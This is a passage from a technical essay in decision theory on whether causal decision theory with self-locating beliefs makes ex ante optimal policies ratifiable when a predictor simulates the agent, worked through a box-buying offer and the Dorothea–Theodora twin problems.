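If the agent is a simulation, it prefers box 1. Taking a box can help only if the other three simulations take the same box and the real agent takes the other one. The other three simulations are about 52 times as likely to agree on box 1 as on box 2, while the real agent is only 3.7 times as likely to take box 1 as box 2. So choosing box 1 is about 14 times as valuable to a simulation as choosing box 2. The difference is about 1.3 millionths of a dollar in each simulation, or 5.3 millionths over all four, which exactly offsets the real agent's preference for box 2.

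The same comparison shows why the split has to be 0.79 to 0.21. For any *p* and *t*, the real agent's preference for box 2 is worth 3*p*⁴(2*t* − 1)(1 − 2*s*), and the four simulations' preference for box 1 is worth 12*p*⁴(2*t* − 1)*s*. Unless *t* is ½, these are equal only when 1 − 2*s* = 4*s*, which gives *s* = 1/6 again. An agent who expected to favour box 1 more strongly would therefore want to switch to box 2, and one who expected to favour it slightly less would want to switch to box 1.

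The simulations also stop the agent from buying too often. If it were certain it was real, it would want to buy whenever it expected a purchase to gain money, without considering how its willingness to buy affects the predictor. Its only ratifiable policy would be to buy about 9.6 per cent of the time, splitting its purchases evenly. At that rate a purchase gains nothing on average, so the policy is worth $0.

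### Worse policies that also pass

As in Dorothea's problem, the best policies are not the only ratifiable ones. If *t* = ½, the real agent and the simulations are indifferent between the boxes, so an even split is ratifiable too, again with *p* at about 0.046. Favouring either box would raise the expected payoff, but only by a second-order amount, as with Dorothea's worst policy.

Always abstaining is worth $0. It is not ratifiable, because a real agent who expects every simulation to abstain can gain 50 cents by buying, while a simulation's choice makes no difference if the real agent never buys.

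Always buying, with a split of 0.79 to 0.21, is worth −$0.75 and is ratifiable. If the agent expects to follow this policy and is real, it would save 75 cents by abstaining. But if it is a simulation, abstaining would make the predictor leave both boxes empty, which would cost the real agent 25 cents on average. Weighted by its credences, buying is better by

(4/5) · 25 − (1/5) · 75 = 5 cents.

An agent who settled on this policy would lose three times as much per round as the buyer in the original Adversarial Offer, and under CDT it would have no reason to change any single action.

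## The same offer when the simulated agent's whole policy is transformed

In the four-simulation offer, the predictor gets a single action from each simulation. A predictor that has the agent's source code may not need samples. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it is natural to imagine the predictor running the agent once and computing the probability of each action directly. The simulated agent thinks the problem through and settles on a policy, which the predictor reads before any coin is tossed.

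Suppose the predictor forecasts each action with a probability equal to the fourth power of the agent's probability of taking it. With the remaining probability, it concludes that the agent will randomise and leaves both boxes empty. This predictor behaves the same way as the one that ran four simulations, so every policy has the same ex ante expected utility as before. The best policies still buy a box about 4.6 per cent of the time, and when they buy, they choose one box nearly four times as often as the other.

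The agent now views its own influence differently, under an assumption called direct transformation. It has credence *q*₁ that it is real, in which case its action applies as normal, and credence *q*₂ that it is simulated, in which case the predictor's dependence function transforms the whole policy it chooses.

### Reading the odds or seeing the action

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study a similar distinction in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. In their game, Alice can pay to analyse a robot that will play for Bob. Mixed-strategy simulation tells her the robot's probabilities, while pure-strategy simulation tells her which action it will actually take. If the robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, knowing the probabilities doesn't help her, but knowing the action lets her win every time. Sampled simulation lies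 between the two, since it shows her an action, but one drawn separately from the action the robot will take.

The difference affects how an agent benefits from being simulated. In one game, Alice can lend Bob $100,000, and Bob submits a robot to act for him. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it defects, it takes her $100,000. If Alice knows the robot's probabilities, she will lend whenever it cooperates with probability at least 5/6, so Bob has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates more often. But a robot that cooperates with probability exactly 5/6 leaves Alice no expected profit to cover the cost of analyzing it, and in the only equilibrium she refuses to lend. With pure-strategy simulation, there is an equilibrium in which both do better.

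### Why the best policy is not ratifiable

Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities of buying box 1 and box 2 under the policy the agent expects to follow, and let *p* = *x* + *y*. Suppose it considers switching to a policy that buys box 1 with probability *a*, buys box 2 with probability *b*, and abstains with probability *c*. If the agent is real, the new policy is worth

R = *a*[3*y*⁴ + (3/2)(1 − *p*)⁴ − 1] + *b*[3*x*⁴ + (3/2)(1 − *p*)⁴ − 1].

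If it is simulated, the real agent still follows the old policy, but the predictor responds to the new one:

S = 3(*ya*⁴ + *xb*⁴ + ½*pc*⁴) − *p*.

The agent values the switch at *q*₁R + *q*₂S.

Cooper and colleagues consider an agent that expects to favour box 1, so *x* is greater than *y*. If it is simulated, its best choice is to buy box 2 for certain. The predictor then fills box 1, which the real agent is more likely to buy, giving the real agent expected winnings of 3*x*. Abstaining for certain would yield 3(*x* + *y*)/2, and buying box 1 for certain would yield only 3*y*. Mixing these choices would make the predictor less likely to fill either box.

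If the agent is real, it prefers box 2 to box 1, because the predictor is more likely to have forecast box 1 and filled box 2. It also prefers buying box 2 to abstaining if the policy it expects to follow has positive ex ante expected utility. Such a policy can make money only if at least one box is worth buying, and box 2 is the better of the two.

So the agent wants to buy box 2 for certain whether it is real or simulated, whatever the values of *q*₁ and *q*₂. A policy that favours box 1 is therefore not ratifiable, and by symmetry neither is one that favours box 2. Each ex ante optimal policy favours one of the boxes, so neither is ratifiable.

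At the optimum that favours box 1, *x* is about 0.0365 and *y* about 0.0098. If the simulated agent follows this policy, the real agent's expected winnings, before paying for a box, are about 5.7 cents. If the simulated agent instead chooses box 2 with certainty, those winnings rise to about 11 cents.

With sampled simulations, the simulated agent preferred box 1, which exactly offset the real agent's preference for box 2. The simulated agent now prefers box 2 because the change being considered is so much larger. If the simulated agent moves only a little probability from box 2 to box 1, the real agent still gains, at the same rate of 5.3 millionths of a dollar per unit of probability that the four simulations produced together. But a complete switch to box 2 also increases the real agent's winnings, because it makes the predictor certain of its forecast. If the simulated agent moved only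 halfway from its policy towards always buying box 2, the real agent's winnings would fall to about 1.1 cents. They rise above 5.7 cents only once the simulated agent buys box 2 about 85 per cent of the time.

### When whole policies are compared, nothing is ratifiable

The argument about the real agent depends on the policy making money. Always buying, with a split of 0.7 to 0.3, loses about 77 cents on average, and a real agent that expected to follow this policy would rather abstain than buy either box. Cooper and colleagues don't treat policies that lose money separately or say whether an even split could be ratifiable. A further calculation covers both cases.

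The real agent's payoff R is linear in *a*, *b* and *c*, so a mixed policy is worth the average of its actions. The simulated agent's payoff S contains fourth powers and is strictly convex whenever *p* is positive, so a mixture of two policies is worth less than the average of their values. If *q*₂ is positive, the weighted sum of R and S is also strictly convex, so only a pure policy can maximize it. Whatever mixed policy the agent expects to follow, it would therefore prefer some pure policy.

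That leaves three candidates. An agent that expects always to abstain would rather buy, just as with sampled simulations. An agent that expects always to buy box 1 would rather buy box 2. If it is real, box 2 is certainly full. If it is simulated, switching makes the predictor fill box 1, which the real agent then buys. For the same reason, an agent that expects always to buy box 2 would rather buy box 1.

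So no policy is ratifiable if both credences are positive. An agent that keeps revising its expectations to match its preferences will switch endlessly between the two boxes. Randomising removed this kind of conflict in Halpern's example of the red and blue boxes, but it can't here because the simulated agent always prefers some pure policy to a mixture.

### When single actions are transformed

Ratifiability, as defined so far, compares actions rather than whole policies, and a transformation function takes an action as input. Cooper and colleagues treat functions that take a whole policy, which they call non-linear transformation functions, as an extension. We can also apply the dependence function to one action at a time, so that if the simulated agent buys box 2, the predictor responds as it would to an agent certain to buy box 2. The value of a mixture is then again the average of the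 values of its actions, so the convexity argument no longer applies.

To the simulated agent, box 1 is then worth 3*y*, box 2 is worth 3*x* and abstaining is worth 3*p*/2, before subtracting the real agent's cost. If *x* is greater than *y*, both the simulated and the real agent prefer box 2 to box 1, so a policy that gives box 1 the higher probability can't be ratifiable, even if it makes money. A ratifiable policy must therefore split its purchases evenly.

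With an even split, the simulated agent is indifferent among all three actions. Each of them makes the predictor fill one box, and the real agent has the same probability, *p*/2, of buying whichever one it fills. Only the real agent's preferences then matter. It is indifferent between buying and abstaining when

(3/2)(1 − *p*)⁴ + (3/16)*p*⁴ = 1,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.096. An agent that expects never to buy would want to buy, and one that expects always to buy would want to abstain, so this is the only ratifiable policy. Each purchase breaks even on average, and the policy is worth exactly $0.

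This would also be the only ratifiable policy for an agent that was certain of being real. Thinking that it might be a simulation doesn't change what the agent does, although it was supposed to lead the agent to the ex ante optimal policy.

The agent's beliefs are also inconsistent in this version. An agent following the best policy knows that the predictor leaves both boxes empty about 17 per cent of the time. Yet it believes that if it is the simulation, any single action it takes will make the predictor fill a box, which implies that the predictor never leaves both empty. Dorothea's beliefs about sampled simulations are consistent. She thought that Theodora would cooperate with probability 0.82 if the simulated agent cooperated and 0.68 if it defected. Weighted by Dorothea's own probabilities of cooperating (0.88) and defecting (0.12), these average about 0.8, which is how often Theodora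 does cooperate.

The uneven split makes the published argument simple, but direct transformation fails with as few as two simulations, where an even split is best. If the predictor squares the agent's probabilities instead of raising them to the fourth power, the ex ante optimal policy is to buy about 9.3 per cent of the time, which is worth about 2.2 cents. When single actions are transformed, the only ratifiable policy is to buy about 19.5 per cent of the time, which is worth nothing. When whole policies are compared, no policy is ratifiable. With one simulation, the dependence function is linear, so direct transformation gives the same result as sampling, and the best policy is ratifiable.

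### A stationary point that is a minimum

Suppose, in the version with whole policies, that *q*₁ and *q*₂ are both ½, as GT would suggest if the predictor runs the agent once. From outside, a small change of policy affects the real agent's payoff through both its purchases and the prediction. From inside, the agent multiplies each effect by ½, so its valuation changes at half the rate of the ex ante expected utility. At the optimum, both rates are zero. There, moving one percentage point of probability from buying to abstaining loses about 0.24 cents if the agent is real and gains about 0.24 cents if it is simulated.

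The ex ante optimal policy is therefore an interior stationary point of the agent's inside valuation. Because that valuation is strictly convex, this point is its unique minimum. So an agent that expects to follow the ex ante optimal policy rates it below every other policy it could switch to. The table gives the real agent's expected payoff in cents, after subtracting the price of any box it buys.

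| Policy the agent considers | If real (½) | If simulated (½) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the best policy | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 2.31 | 1.16 |
| Always buy box 1 | 24.09 | −1.69 | 11.20 |
| Always buy box 2 | 24.09 | 6.32 | 15.21 |

If the credences are unequal, the optimum is not even a stationary point. An agent might treat the predictor's rule as equivalent to four simulations and adopt credences of 1/5 and 4/5. Moving a percentage point of probability to abstaining would then seem to gain about 0.14 cents. These credences were correct with sampled simulations because each simulation controlled one of the four samples. If one choice of policy determines all four samples, the agent counts their influence twice.

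The absent-minded driver makes the same mistake when he combines GT credences with a choice of policy for both exits. He still has a self-consistent policy, continuing with probability 4/9, because his valuation is concave. In the offer, equal credences remove the double count, but the agent still has no self-consistent policy because its valuation is convex.

Direct transformation doesn't always fail. Suppose Dorothea has a credence of ⅓ in being herself and ⅓ in being Theodora at each waking. If she is Theodora, her whole policy passes through Theodora's dependence function at that waking. When she expects to cooperate with probability *p* and considers *q* instead, the part of her valuation that depends on *q* is

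2F(*p*)F(*q*) − (2/3)*q*.

If *p* is about 0.88, this is highest when *q* = *p*, so the best policy is ratifiable. The worst policy, cooperating with probability 0.36, was ratifiable with sampled simulations but is not ratifiable here. Always defecting is still ratifiable. In this problem, comparing whole policies gives better results than sampling because Theodora's dependence function curves the right way near the best policy.

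Dorothea does worse when the transformation applies to single actions. Her causal advantage from cooperating is then (4F(*p*) − 2)/3, so the ratifiable policies are always defecting, cooperating half the time and always cooperating. The best of these is worth about 2.08, compared with 2.19 for the ex ante optimum.

### Choosing the odds by a coin

The absence of any ratifiable policy can also be explained by the fact that when an agent chooses a policy for the predictor to read, setting the probabilities is itself an act, and the agent might randomise over that too. In the games of Kovařík and colleagues, Bob can randomise over which robot to submit. This may not be equivalent to submitting a single robot with averaged probabilities, because Alice can analyse the robot but not Bob.

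Suppose the buyer can do the same. It tosses a coin to decide between always buying box 1 and always buying box 2. The simulation makes its own toss, and the predictor sees only the result. The predictor is then certain which box the agent will buy and fills the other one, which the real agent chooses half the time. Tossing the coin earns 50 cents on average, as with one sampled simulation, and is also ratifiable. If the agent is real, both boxes are equally good and better than abstaining. If it is simulated, every pure policy makes the predictor fill exactly one box, and a mixed policy can only reduce the chance that the predictor fills any.

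But this differs from the original offer, in which the predictor punishes randomising between the boxes. A predictor that read all of the agent's code would also detect the first coin and treat it as part of the policy, so the simulated agent couldn't randomise over anything the predictor reads. Like the driver without a coin, it would have no ratifiable policy. Comparing whole policies thus treats each policy as a pure act and gives the agent no way to mix them. Cooper and colleagues note that ratifiability works badly for agents that can't randomise, even in much simpler problems.

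### Are the beliefs at fault?

Cooper and colleagues call direct transformation unpromising because its recommendations are neither ex ante optimal nor intuitive. In their view, CDT needs sound beliefs about what a single action would do given the agent's policy, but not about what would happen if the agent adopted an entirely different policy. The simulated buyer relies on beliefs about a different policy, because it imagines raising its probability of buying box 2 from about 1 per cent to 100 per cent.

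Comparing the two models of the predictor also supports this diagnosis. A predictor that reads the agent's probabilities and raises them to the fourth power behaves exactly like one that runs four simulations. If an agent should identify with a dependant only on the basis of how the dependant behaves, it should reason the same way about both predictors. Sampling-based beliefs make the best policy ratifiable against either predictor, and they correctly describe how the prediction responds to any change in policy.

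This argument is weaker if self-locating beliefs are literal beliefs about where one is. Suppose the agent knows that the predictor runs a single copy and reads its probabilities. The policy that the copy settles on then determines all four factors in the calculation. The agent would have to pretend that there are four simulations, each making one choice, to justify a policy it already wants to follow. Someone who takes the simulation argument literally, as Neal does, has little reason to accept that.

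It isn't obvious that inside beliefs should fit the ex ante optimum. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues against a similar demand on evidential reasoners. Some people reject either EDT or self-locating updates because combining them leads to double counting and exposes an agent to series of bets that lose money overall, but the post defends keeping both. A defender of direct transformation could likewise insist that true beliefs are worth some losses. But when whole policies are compared, the buyer has no policy it can expect to follow without wanting to change it, so accepting a loss would not settle what it should do.

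### Is ratifiability the wrong test?

The alternative is to keep the beliefs and abandon ratifiability. For a related problem, Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent could choose the ex ante optimal policy under some prior belief about its own actions, even if that belief was false. This doesn't help much here. When whole policies are compared, an agent that expects to buy with any positive probability prefers some pure policy to every mixed one, and an agent that expects never to buy prefers buying, so no expectation leads to the ex ante optimal policy. When single actions are transformed, an agent that expects to buy 9.6 per cent of the time, with an even split, is indifferent among all three actions. It could therefore choose the ex ante optimal policy, but only by breaking the tie in that policy's favour and acting differently from how it expected.

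A less drastic proposal tests only whether a small change of policy would bring a first-order gain. With equal credences, the ex ante optimum passes this test because it is a stationary point. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* uses a linear test throughout. The test calculates the value of a one-time deviation by extrapolating from the current policy's expected utility along the slope, so the value of a randomised deviation is the average of the values of the actions it mixes. In the problems the paper covers, all the choices are the agent's own, and the slope correctly ranks single actions. Under direct transformation, the same rule leaves out the curvature that makes the buyer want to switch.

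But an agent needs some reason to ignore that curvature. If it can choose a whole policy for the predictor to read, it can make large changes as well as small ones. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) suggest a possible reason in defending the one-action approach to the driver's problem. They regard the optimality of each action as a fundamental principle of decision making that complements the usual notions of equilibrium. On this view, the buyer should evaluate single actions and leave whole policies to the planning stage. That rules out comparing whole policies, but passing single actions through the dependence function still leads to a policy worth $0. So the agent also needs a better account of what each action does, which means revising its beliefs after all.

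### Committing in advance

One could also conclude that the agent should choose its policy beforehand and not reconsider. Piccione and Rubinstein called commitment to the driver's ex ante optimal plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They also pointed out that comparing whole plans at an exit assumes the driver can commit himself from then on. If he knows he can reconsider at the next exit, he is naive to expect his new plan to last.

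They also suggested avoiding the problem by giving up expected utility maximisation when the probabilities of the agent's possible positions depend on what it does. Leonard Savage's standard theory of decision treats states of the world as independent of acts, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first. That dependence doesn't explain the buyer's difficulty, because the prediction and the purchase each happen once whatever the agent does, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ can stay fixed throughout.

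*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* distinguishes rationally choosable plans from rationally implementable ones. A plan is choosable if it would be a rational choice among all possible plans, and implementable if the agent could rationally do what it prescribes at each point of choice. For an agent that counts the effects of its policy on the prediction, the best buying policy is choosable. Under direct transformation it is not implementable, because an agent that expects to follow it wants to buy box 2 instead. A commitment would keep the agent to the policy by preventing it from acting on that preference.

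A more ambitious proposal is that agents should choose between policies. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, develops a policy-based version of CDT for agents whose source code others may read. It still evaluates choices by their causal effects, but treats predictors and simulations as relevant because they respond to how the agent may act. If the buyer's policy causes both the prediction and the purchase, evaluating the policy by its effects gives its ex ante expected utility. The buyer would then buy 4.6 per cent of the time and wouldn't need to wonder whether it was a simulation.

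A drawback of this approach is that the agent ignores some of what it observes. Barnett accepts that this is counterintuitive but argues that a theory must have this feature for predictors and simulations to matter in the right way, and that it is an advantage when an agent needs to give reliable assurances. Halpern and Pass express the opposing intuition that an agent with imperfect recall will still want to play optimally in all situations.

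Commitment would get the buyer its 1.1 cents, but it doesn't answer the original question of whether an agent already inside the problem has a reason to follow the best policy. The offer also doesn't show that the agent lacks such a reason, since the same policy is ratifiable against the same predictor if the agent reasons in terms of samples. The case for commitment is stronger for an agent that knows the predictor reads a single copy's probabilities and refuses to believe otherwise.

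## A repair that works for smooth dependence: the twin with a square-root rule

Under direct transformation, the buyer relied on beliefs about policies far from the one it expected to follow. Using sampled actions avoids this problem, but only if a fixed number of samples can reproduce the dependant's behaviour. No fixed number is enough to do this in the second version of Dorothea and Theodora's problem.

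As before, Dorothea gains 2 by defecting, and she gains 3 if Theodora cooperates at both wakings. This time, Dorothea takes a drug before she decides. With probability 0.2 it confuses her and she chooses at random, with even odds. Otherwise it has no effect. If her policy is to cooperate with probability *p*, she ends up cooperating with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1.

Dorothea thinks that Theodora is as likely to cooperate at both wakings as the drugged Dorothea is to cooperate once. Since Theodora's two choices are independent, she cooperates at each waking with probability

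F(*p*) = √(0.8*p* + 0.1).

This is about 0.32 if Dorothea's policy is always to defect and about 0.95 if it is always to cooperate. The square root disappears from the ex ante expected utility, because only double cooperation counts:

EU(*p*) = 2[1 − (0.8*p* + 0.1)] + 3(0.8*p* + 0.1) = 2.1 + 0.8*p*.

The ex ante optimal policy is therefore to always cooperate, which is worth 2.9, while always defecting is worth 2.1. A causal reasoner who is sure she is Dorothea still defects.

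A procedure that takes a fixed number of samples can produce only polynomials in *p*. F is not a polynomial, because its square, 0.8*p* + 0.1, has degree one, and the square of a polynomial always has even degree. By Keane and O'Brien's criterion, a procedure with no upper limit on the number of samples could reproduce F, because F is continuous and stays well away from 0 and 1. But Cooper and colleagues replace each of Theodora's positions with a chain of fixed length, so they approximate F instead.

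### Ever larger samples

Suppose that each time Theodora wakes, she runs *N* simulations of Dorothea, finds the share that cooperate, and applies the square-root rule to that share. If seven out of ten cooperate, for example, she cooperates with probability √0.7, or about 0.84. As *N* grows, the share gets closer to *p*, and Theodora's behaviour gets closer to F.

If Dorothea is one of these simulations, cooperating raises the share by 1/*N*. This raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that waking by about 0.4/(*N* · F(*p*)). It helps only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, which has a probability of about F(*p*). The two factors of F(*p*) cancel, so each simulated cooperation adds about 0.4/*N* to the chance of double cooperation. There are 2*N* simulations and one real Dorothea, who loses an expected 1.6 by cooperating, since the drug overrides her one time in five. The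 causal advantage of cooperating is therefore about

[2*N* · 3 · 0.4/*N* − 1.6] / (2*N* + 1) = 0.8/(2*N* + 1).

This is positive, so certain cooperation is the only ratifiable policy if *N* is large enough, and three samples are enough. With one or two, always defecting is also ratifiable, because Theodora's approximate rule responds too weakly when *p* is near zero.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, for every continuous dependence function, the optimal policies of the approximate problems are all ratifiable and converge to the optimal policies of the original problem.

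However, being the limit of ratifiable policies is a weak property. In a problem where a single dependant acts once, and the agent gets 1 if the dependant takes a certain action and 0 otherwise, the ex ante expected utility is F(*p*). If we add very low but very steep ripples to a good approximation of F, the result is still close to F, but it is flat at the top and bottom of each ripple, and every flat point is a ratifiable policy of the approximate problem. With ever finer ripples, any policy can be the limit of ratifiable ones. The optimal policies have a stronger property, since some sequence of ratifiable policies converges to them whichever approximations we choose. Cooper and colleagues think that far fewer policies are likely to have this property, but they don't work out which ones do.

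The credences are also a problem. With 100 samples at each waking, Dorothea's credence in being herself is 1/201, and the causal advantage of cooperating is about 0.004. Both shrink towards zero as *N* grows. She can reason with any finite *N*, but the model is not exact for any finite *N*, and in the limit she would be certain that she is a simulation with no influence.

### A model that is accurate only nearby

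For exact copies, whether a policy is ratifiable depends only on how ex ante expected utility changes with small shifts away from it. So a simulation model doesn't have to match the dependence function everywhere. It needs to match only its value and its slope at the expected policy π. For a small shift towards any other policy π′, the requirement is

F(π + ε(π′ − π)) = E[*g*(A₁, …, A_*N*)] + o(ε),

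where the *N* actions come from the shifted policy and o(ε) is an error that becomes negligible relative to ε as ε shrinks. Both *N* and the rule *g* may differ from one expected policy to another.

If Dorothea expects to cooperate for certain, one simulation per waking is enough. At *p* = 1, F is about 0.949 and its slope is about 0.422. Suppose Theodora cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulation cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. Her chance of cooperating is then 0.527 + 0.422*p*, which is the tangent to F at *p* = 1. The tangent differs from F by only about 0.001 at *p* = 0.9, but at *p* = 0 it gives 0.53 instead of 0.32.

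The model has three positions, each occurring once: Dorothea's own decision and the simulation at each of Theodora's wakings. Dorothea gives each a credence of ⅓. If she is herself, cooperating costs her an expected 1.6. If she is a simulation, it raises the chance of double cooperation by 0.422 · 0.949 = 0.4, which is worth 1.2. The causal advantage of cooperating is

⅔ · 1.2 − ⅓ · 1.6 = 4/15,

so certain cooperation is ratifiable.

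If Dorothea expected always to defect, she would need to imagine two simulations at each waking rather than one, because the tangent to F at *p* = 0 has a slope of about 1.26 and would reach 1.58 at *p* = 1, which is not a probability. The simulations she believes in vary with the policy she expects to follow. Cooper and colleagues treat this connection as evidential, not causal. Expecting a different policy would be evidence of a different set of simulations, but her present action doesn't change which simulations Theodora runs.

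They prove that a local model of this kind exists at a policy exactly when the dependence function is differentiable there. If the function is differentiable everywhere, the ratifiable policies are those that meet the derivative condition. In this problem, the drug makes the function differentiable. Without the drug, Theodora would cooperate with probability √*p*, whose slope is infinite at *p* = 0, so no local model would exist for a Dorothea who expected to always defect.

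### Weights instead of simulations

Cooper and colleagues also give a method that needs no simulations, which they call generalised generalised thirding (GGT). It uses the linear approximation to the dependence function directly. For each dependant *j*, the agent chooses a weight ρ_*j*(π), which can't be negative, and a transformation function τ_*j*(*a*, π), which gives the probabilities of the dependant's actions if the agent takes action *a* in the dependant's position. For every π′, they must satisfy

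F_*j*(π + ε(π′ − π)) = F_*j*(π) + ε ρ_*j*(π) · [Σ π′(*a*) τ_*j*(*a*, π) − F_*j*(π)] + o(ε), summing over actions *a*.

In other words, if the agent's policy moves towards *a*, the dependant's policy moves towards τ_*j*(*a*, π) at ρ_*j* times the speed.

The credences are those of generalised thirding (GT), except that each position counts in proportion to its dependant's weight. If position *s* belongs to dependant *j*(*s*), then

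P_GGT(*s* | π) = ρ_*j*(*s*)(π) · E[#(*s*) | π] / Σ ρ_*j*(*s*′)(π) · E[#(*s*′) | π], summing over all positions *s*′.

If the denominator is zero, no dependant responds to small changes in the policy, and the agent may divide its credence in any way among the positions that can occur. For an exact copy, the weight can be 1 and the transformation function can leave the action unchanged, which gives GT again.

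Suitable weights and transformation functions exist whenever the dependence functions are differentiable. The main theorem is that a policy is then ratifiable under CDT with GGT exactly when it meets the derivative condition. Every ex ante optimal policy is therefore ratifiable. As with exact copies, the proof adds up the effects of single deviations, but it now also uses the chain rule to take account of how quickly each dependant responds. If W(π) is the total weight, meaning the sum of ρ_*j*(π) times the expected number of times that *j* acts, then

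D(*a*, π) = W(π) · [CEU(*a* | π) − CEU(π | π)].

If the agent can make several observations, it applies the method separately to each one, holding fixed what it would do after the others. The derivative condition must then hold for every observation.

A local model with *N* simulations is a special case of GGT with weight *N*. But the smallest possible weight can be less than the number of simulations required. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which the dependant acts with probability 16*p*⁴/(1 + 16*p*⁴). At *p* = ½, this probability is ½ and its slope is 2. A weight of 2 is enough if the agent assumes that the dependant does whatever the agent does. Two simulations are not enough, because each would have to determine the dependant's action on its own, and they sometimes disagree. A majority vote would need seven simulations to reach a slope this steep.

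### Two sets of credences for Dorothea

For Theodora, Cooper and colleagues choose a weight of 2 and these probabilities that she cooperates:

if Dorothea cooperates: (0.3 + 0.6*p*) / √(0.8*p* + 0.1)

if Dorothea defects: (0.1 + 0.6*p*) / √(0.8*p* + 0.1)

The difference is 0.2/F(*p*), which is half the slope of F. A weight of 2 works at every *p*, but any weight below about 1.85 fails at *p* = 0.

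Dorothea's own weight is 0.8, and her action goes through unchanged. (This doesn't quite fit the definition if the drug's random choices are part of Dorothea's dependence function. At *p* = 1, for example, an unchanged action would mean that she always cooperates, when in fact she does so with probability 0.9. The figures are right if we treat the confusion as a chance event, so that a clear-headed Dorothea chooses in 80 per cent of runs.)

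Theodora acts twice, so the total weight is 0.8 + 2 · 2 = 4.8, and Dorothea's credence in being herself is 0.8/4.8 = 1/6. In that case cooperating costs her 2. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance of double cooperation by (0.2/F(*p*)) · F(*p*) = 0.2, which is worth 0.6. The causal advantage of cooperating is

5/6 · 0.6 − 1/6 · 2 = 1/6.

It is the same at every *p*, so cooperating with certainty is the only ratifiable policy. The table compares these figures with those of the local simulation model, assuming Dorothea is certain she will cooperate.

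| | Local simulation model | GGT with weights 0.8 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in being Dorothea | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Cost of cooperating if she is Dorothea | 1.6 | 2 |
| Gain from cooperating if she is Theodora | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Causal advantage of cooperating | 4/15 | 1/6 |
| Total weight | 3 | 4.8 |
| Advantage multiplied by total weight | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last row is the slope of EU, as the formula for D(*a*, π) requires. Dorothea may increase Theodora's weight, but she must then assume that each action influences Theodora less. This changes the size of the causal advantage but never its sign.

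### The predictor's weight in the four-sample offer

The offer to the randomising buyer also has a smooth dependence function, so GGT applies whether the predictor runs four simulations or reads one copy's probabilities and raises them to the fourth power. Cooper and colleagues don't work out the weights for this case, but their definition implies a minimum.

Let *x*, *y* and *c* be the probabilities that the agent buys box 1, buys box 2 and abstains. The predictor fills box 1 with probability

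*f* = *y*⁴ + ½*c*⁴.

Now suppose the agent's policy shifts towards buying box 1 by a small amount ε. Both *y* and *c* shrink by a factor of 1 − ε, so *f* shrinks by a factor of (1 − ε)⁴, which is approximately 1 − 4ε. If the predictor's weight is ρ, and τ is the probability that it fills box 1 when the simulated agent buys box 1, the definition requires

ρ(τ − *f*) = −4*f*, and therefore τ = (1 − 4/ρ)*f*.

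Since a probability can't be negative, ρ must be at least 4. (If the agent always buys box 1, *f* is zero, but the same argument applies to box 2.) A weight of exactly 4 is possible, as in the four-sample model. In that case τ is zero, because a predictor that sees a simulation buy box 1 never fills that box.

The real agent and the predictor each act once. If the real agent has weight 1, as an exact copy normally would, its credence in being simulated is ρ/(ρ + 1), which is at least 4/5. This rules out the even credences from the previous section. The definition does allow the real agent a larger weight, but then it would have to believe that its action takes effect only some of the time. With a weight of 4, it could again have even credences, but it would have to believe, without any reason, that its decision to buy a box had only a one-in-four chance of taking effect and that it would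 otherwise act at random according to its expected policy.

A weight above 4 does no harm. For the policy of always buying with a split of 0.79 to 0.21, buying was better than abstaining by 5 cents with a weight of 4. With a weight of 8, the agent has a credence of 8/9 in being simulated but half as much influence in that position as before. Buying is then better by about 2.8 cents, so this losing policy is still ratifiable. GGT accepts the same policies as sampling, including the bad ones.

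### Are the beliefs fitted to the answer?

These beliefs may seem reverse-engineered. Nothing in the story implies that Dorothea should assign probability 5/6 to being Theodora. The number comes from a definition that makes the ex ante optimal policy pass. Conitzer described a milder form of this approach, in which we work out what actions each candidate belief prescribes and ask whether they seem reasonable on reflection, as a natural way to try to settle disputes about Sleeping Beauty. GGT goes further by constructing beliefs to prescribe the right actions.

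The requirement that self-locating beliefs not depend on the utilities partly answers this charge. Suppose that Theodora's double cooperation is worth only 1.5 to Dorothea, instead of 3. The ex ante expected utility becomes 1.95 − 0.4*p*, so the best policy is now always to defect. Dorothea has to keep the same credences and transformation functions as before, and the causal advantage of cooperating becomes

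5/6 · 0.3 − 1/6 · 2 = −1/12.

She defects, as she should. Credences chosen just to make her cooperate would have given the wrong answer here. Her actual credences depend on how Theodora's behaviour varies with Dorothea's, and they give the right answer for any payoffs. They are still designed to meet a general standard, that the ex ante optimal policy should be ratifiable, but not to produce a particular action.

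Critics can also object that the local beliefs are false. The local model implies that if Dorothea always defected, Theodora would cooperate twice with probability 0.28, but the true probability is 0.1. As a result, the value it gives for always defecting is 2.63 instead of 2.1. Cooper and colleagues reply that CDT needs sound beliefs only about single actions, and that these beliefs are sound if they are right about small deviations from the expected policy.

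This reply explains why a local model is enough to test a policy, but it doesn't show that the model describes anything real. Suppose Dorothea expects to cooperate for certain and wonders what would happen if she were Theodora and defected. Theodora would then cooperate with probability 0.53 according to the local model, but 0.74 according to GGT with a weight of 2. These probabilities can't both be facts about Theodora, and the problem gives no reason to prefer either. The problem determines only Theodora's total response, which is the weight multiplied by the effect of a single action.

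If a predictor actually runs four simulations, the agent can set the weight to 4, and its credences are ordinary GT beliefs about a process it knows is happening. Dorothea has no such process from which to set her weight. On the view Adlam defends in *Against Self-Location* (2024), this would not be a special defect of GGT. Adlam distinguishes pure self-locating credences from those that are only superficially about one's location, and argues that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign the pure kind. On this view, pure self-locating credences encode the agent's goals for practical purposes.

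If Adlam is right, there is no correct answer about which credences to hold, so Dorothea makes no mistake by choosing ones that suit the ex ante standard. But then the credences can't give her an independent reason to accept that standard. A causal reasoner who cares about how well her policy does overall could use them to express that concern. A causal reasoner who doesn't care about this could choose different credences and defect, and GGT would give her no argument against doing so.

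## Poisoned wine and shared coin flips: cases no self-locating belief can repair

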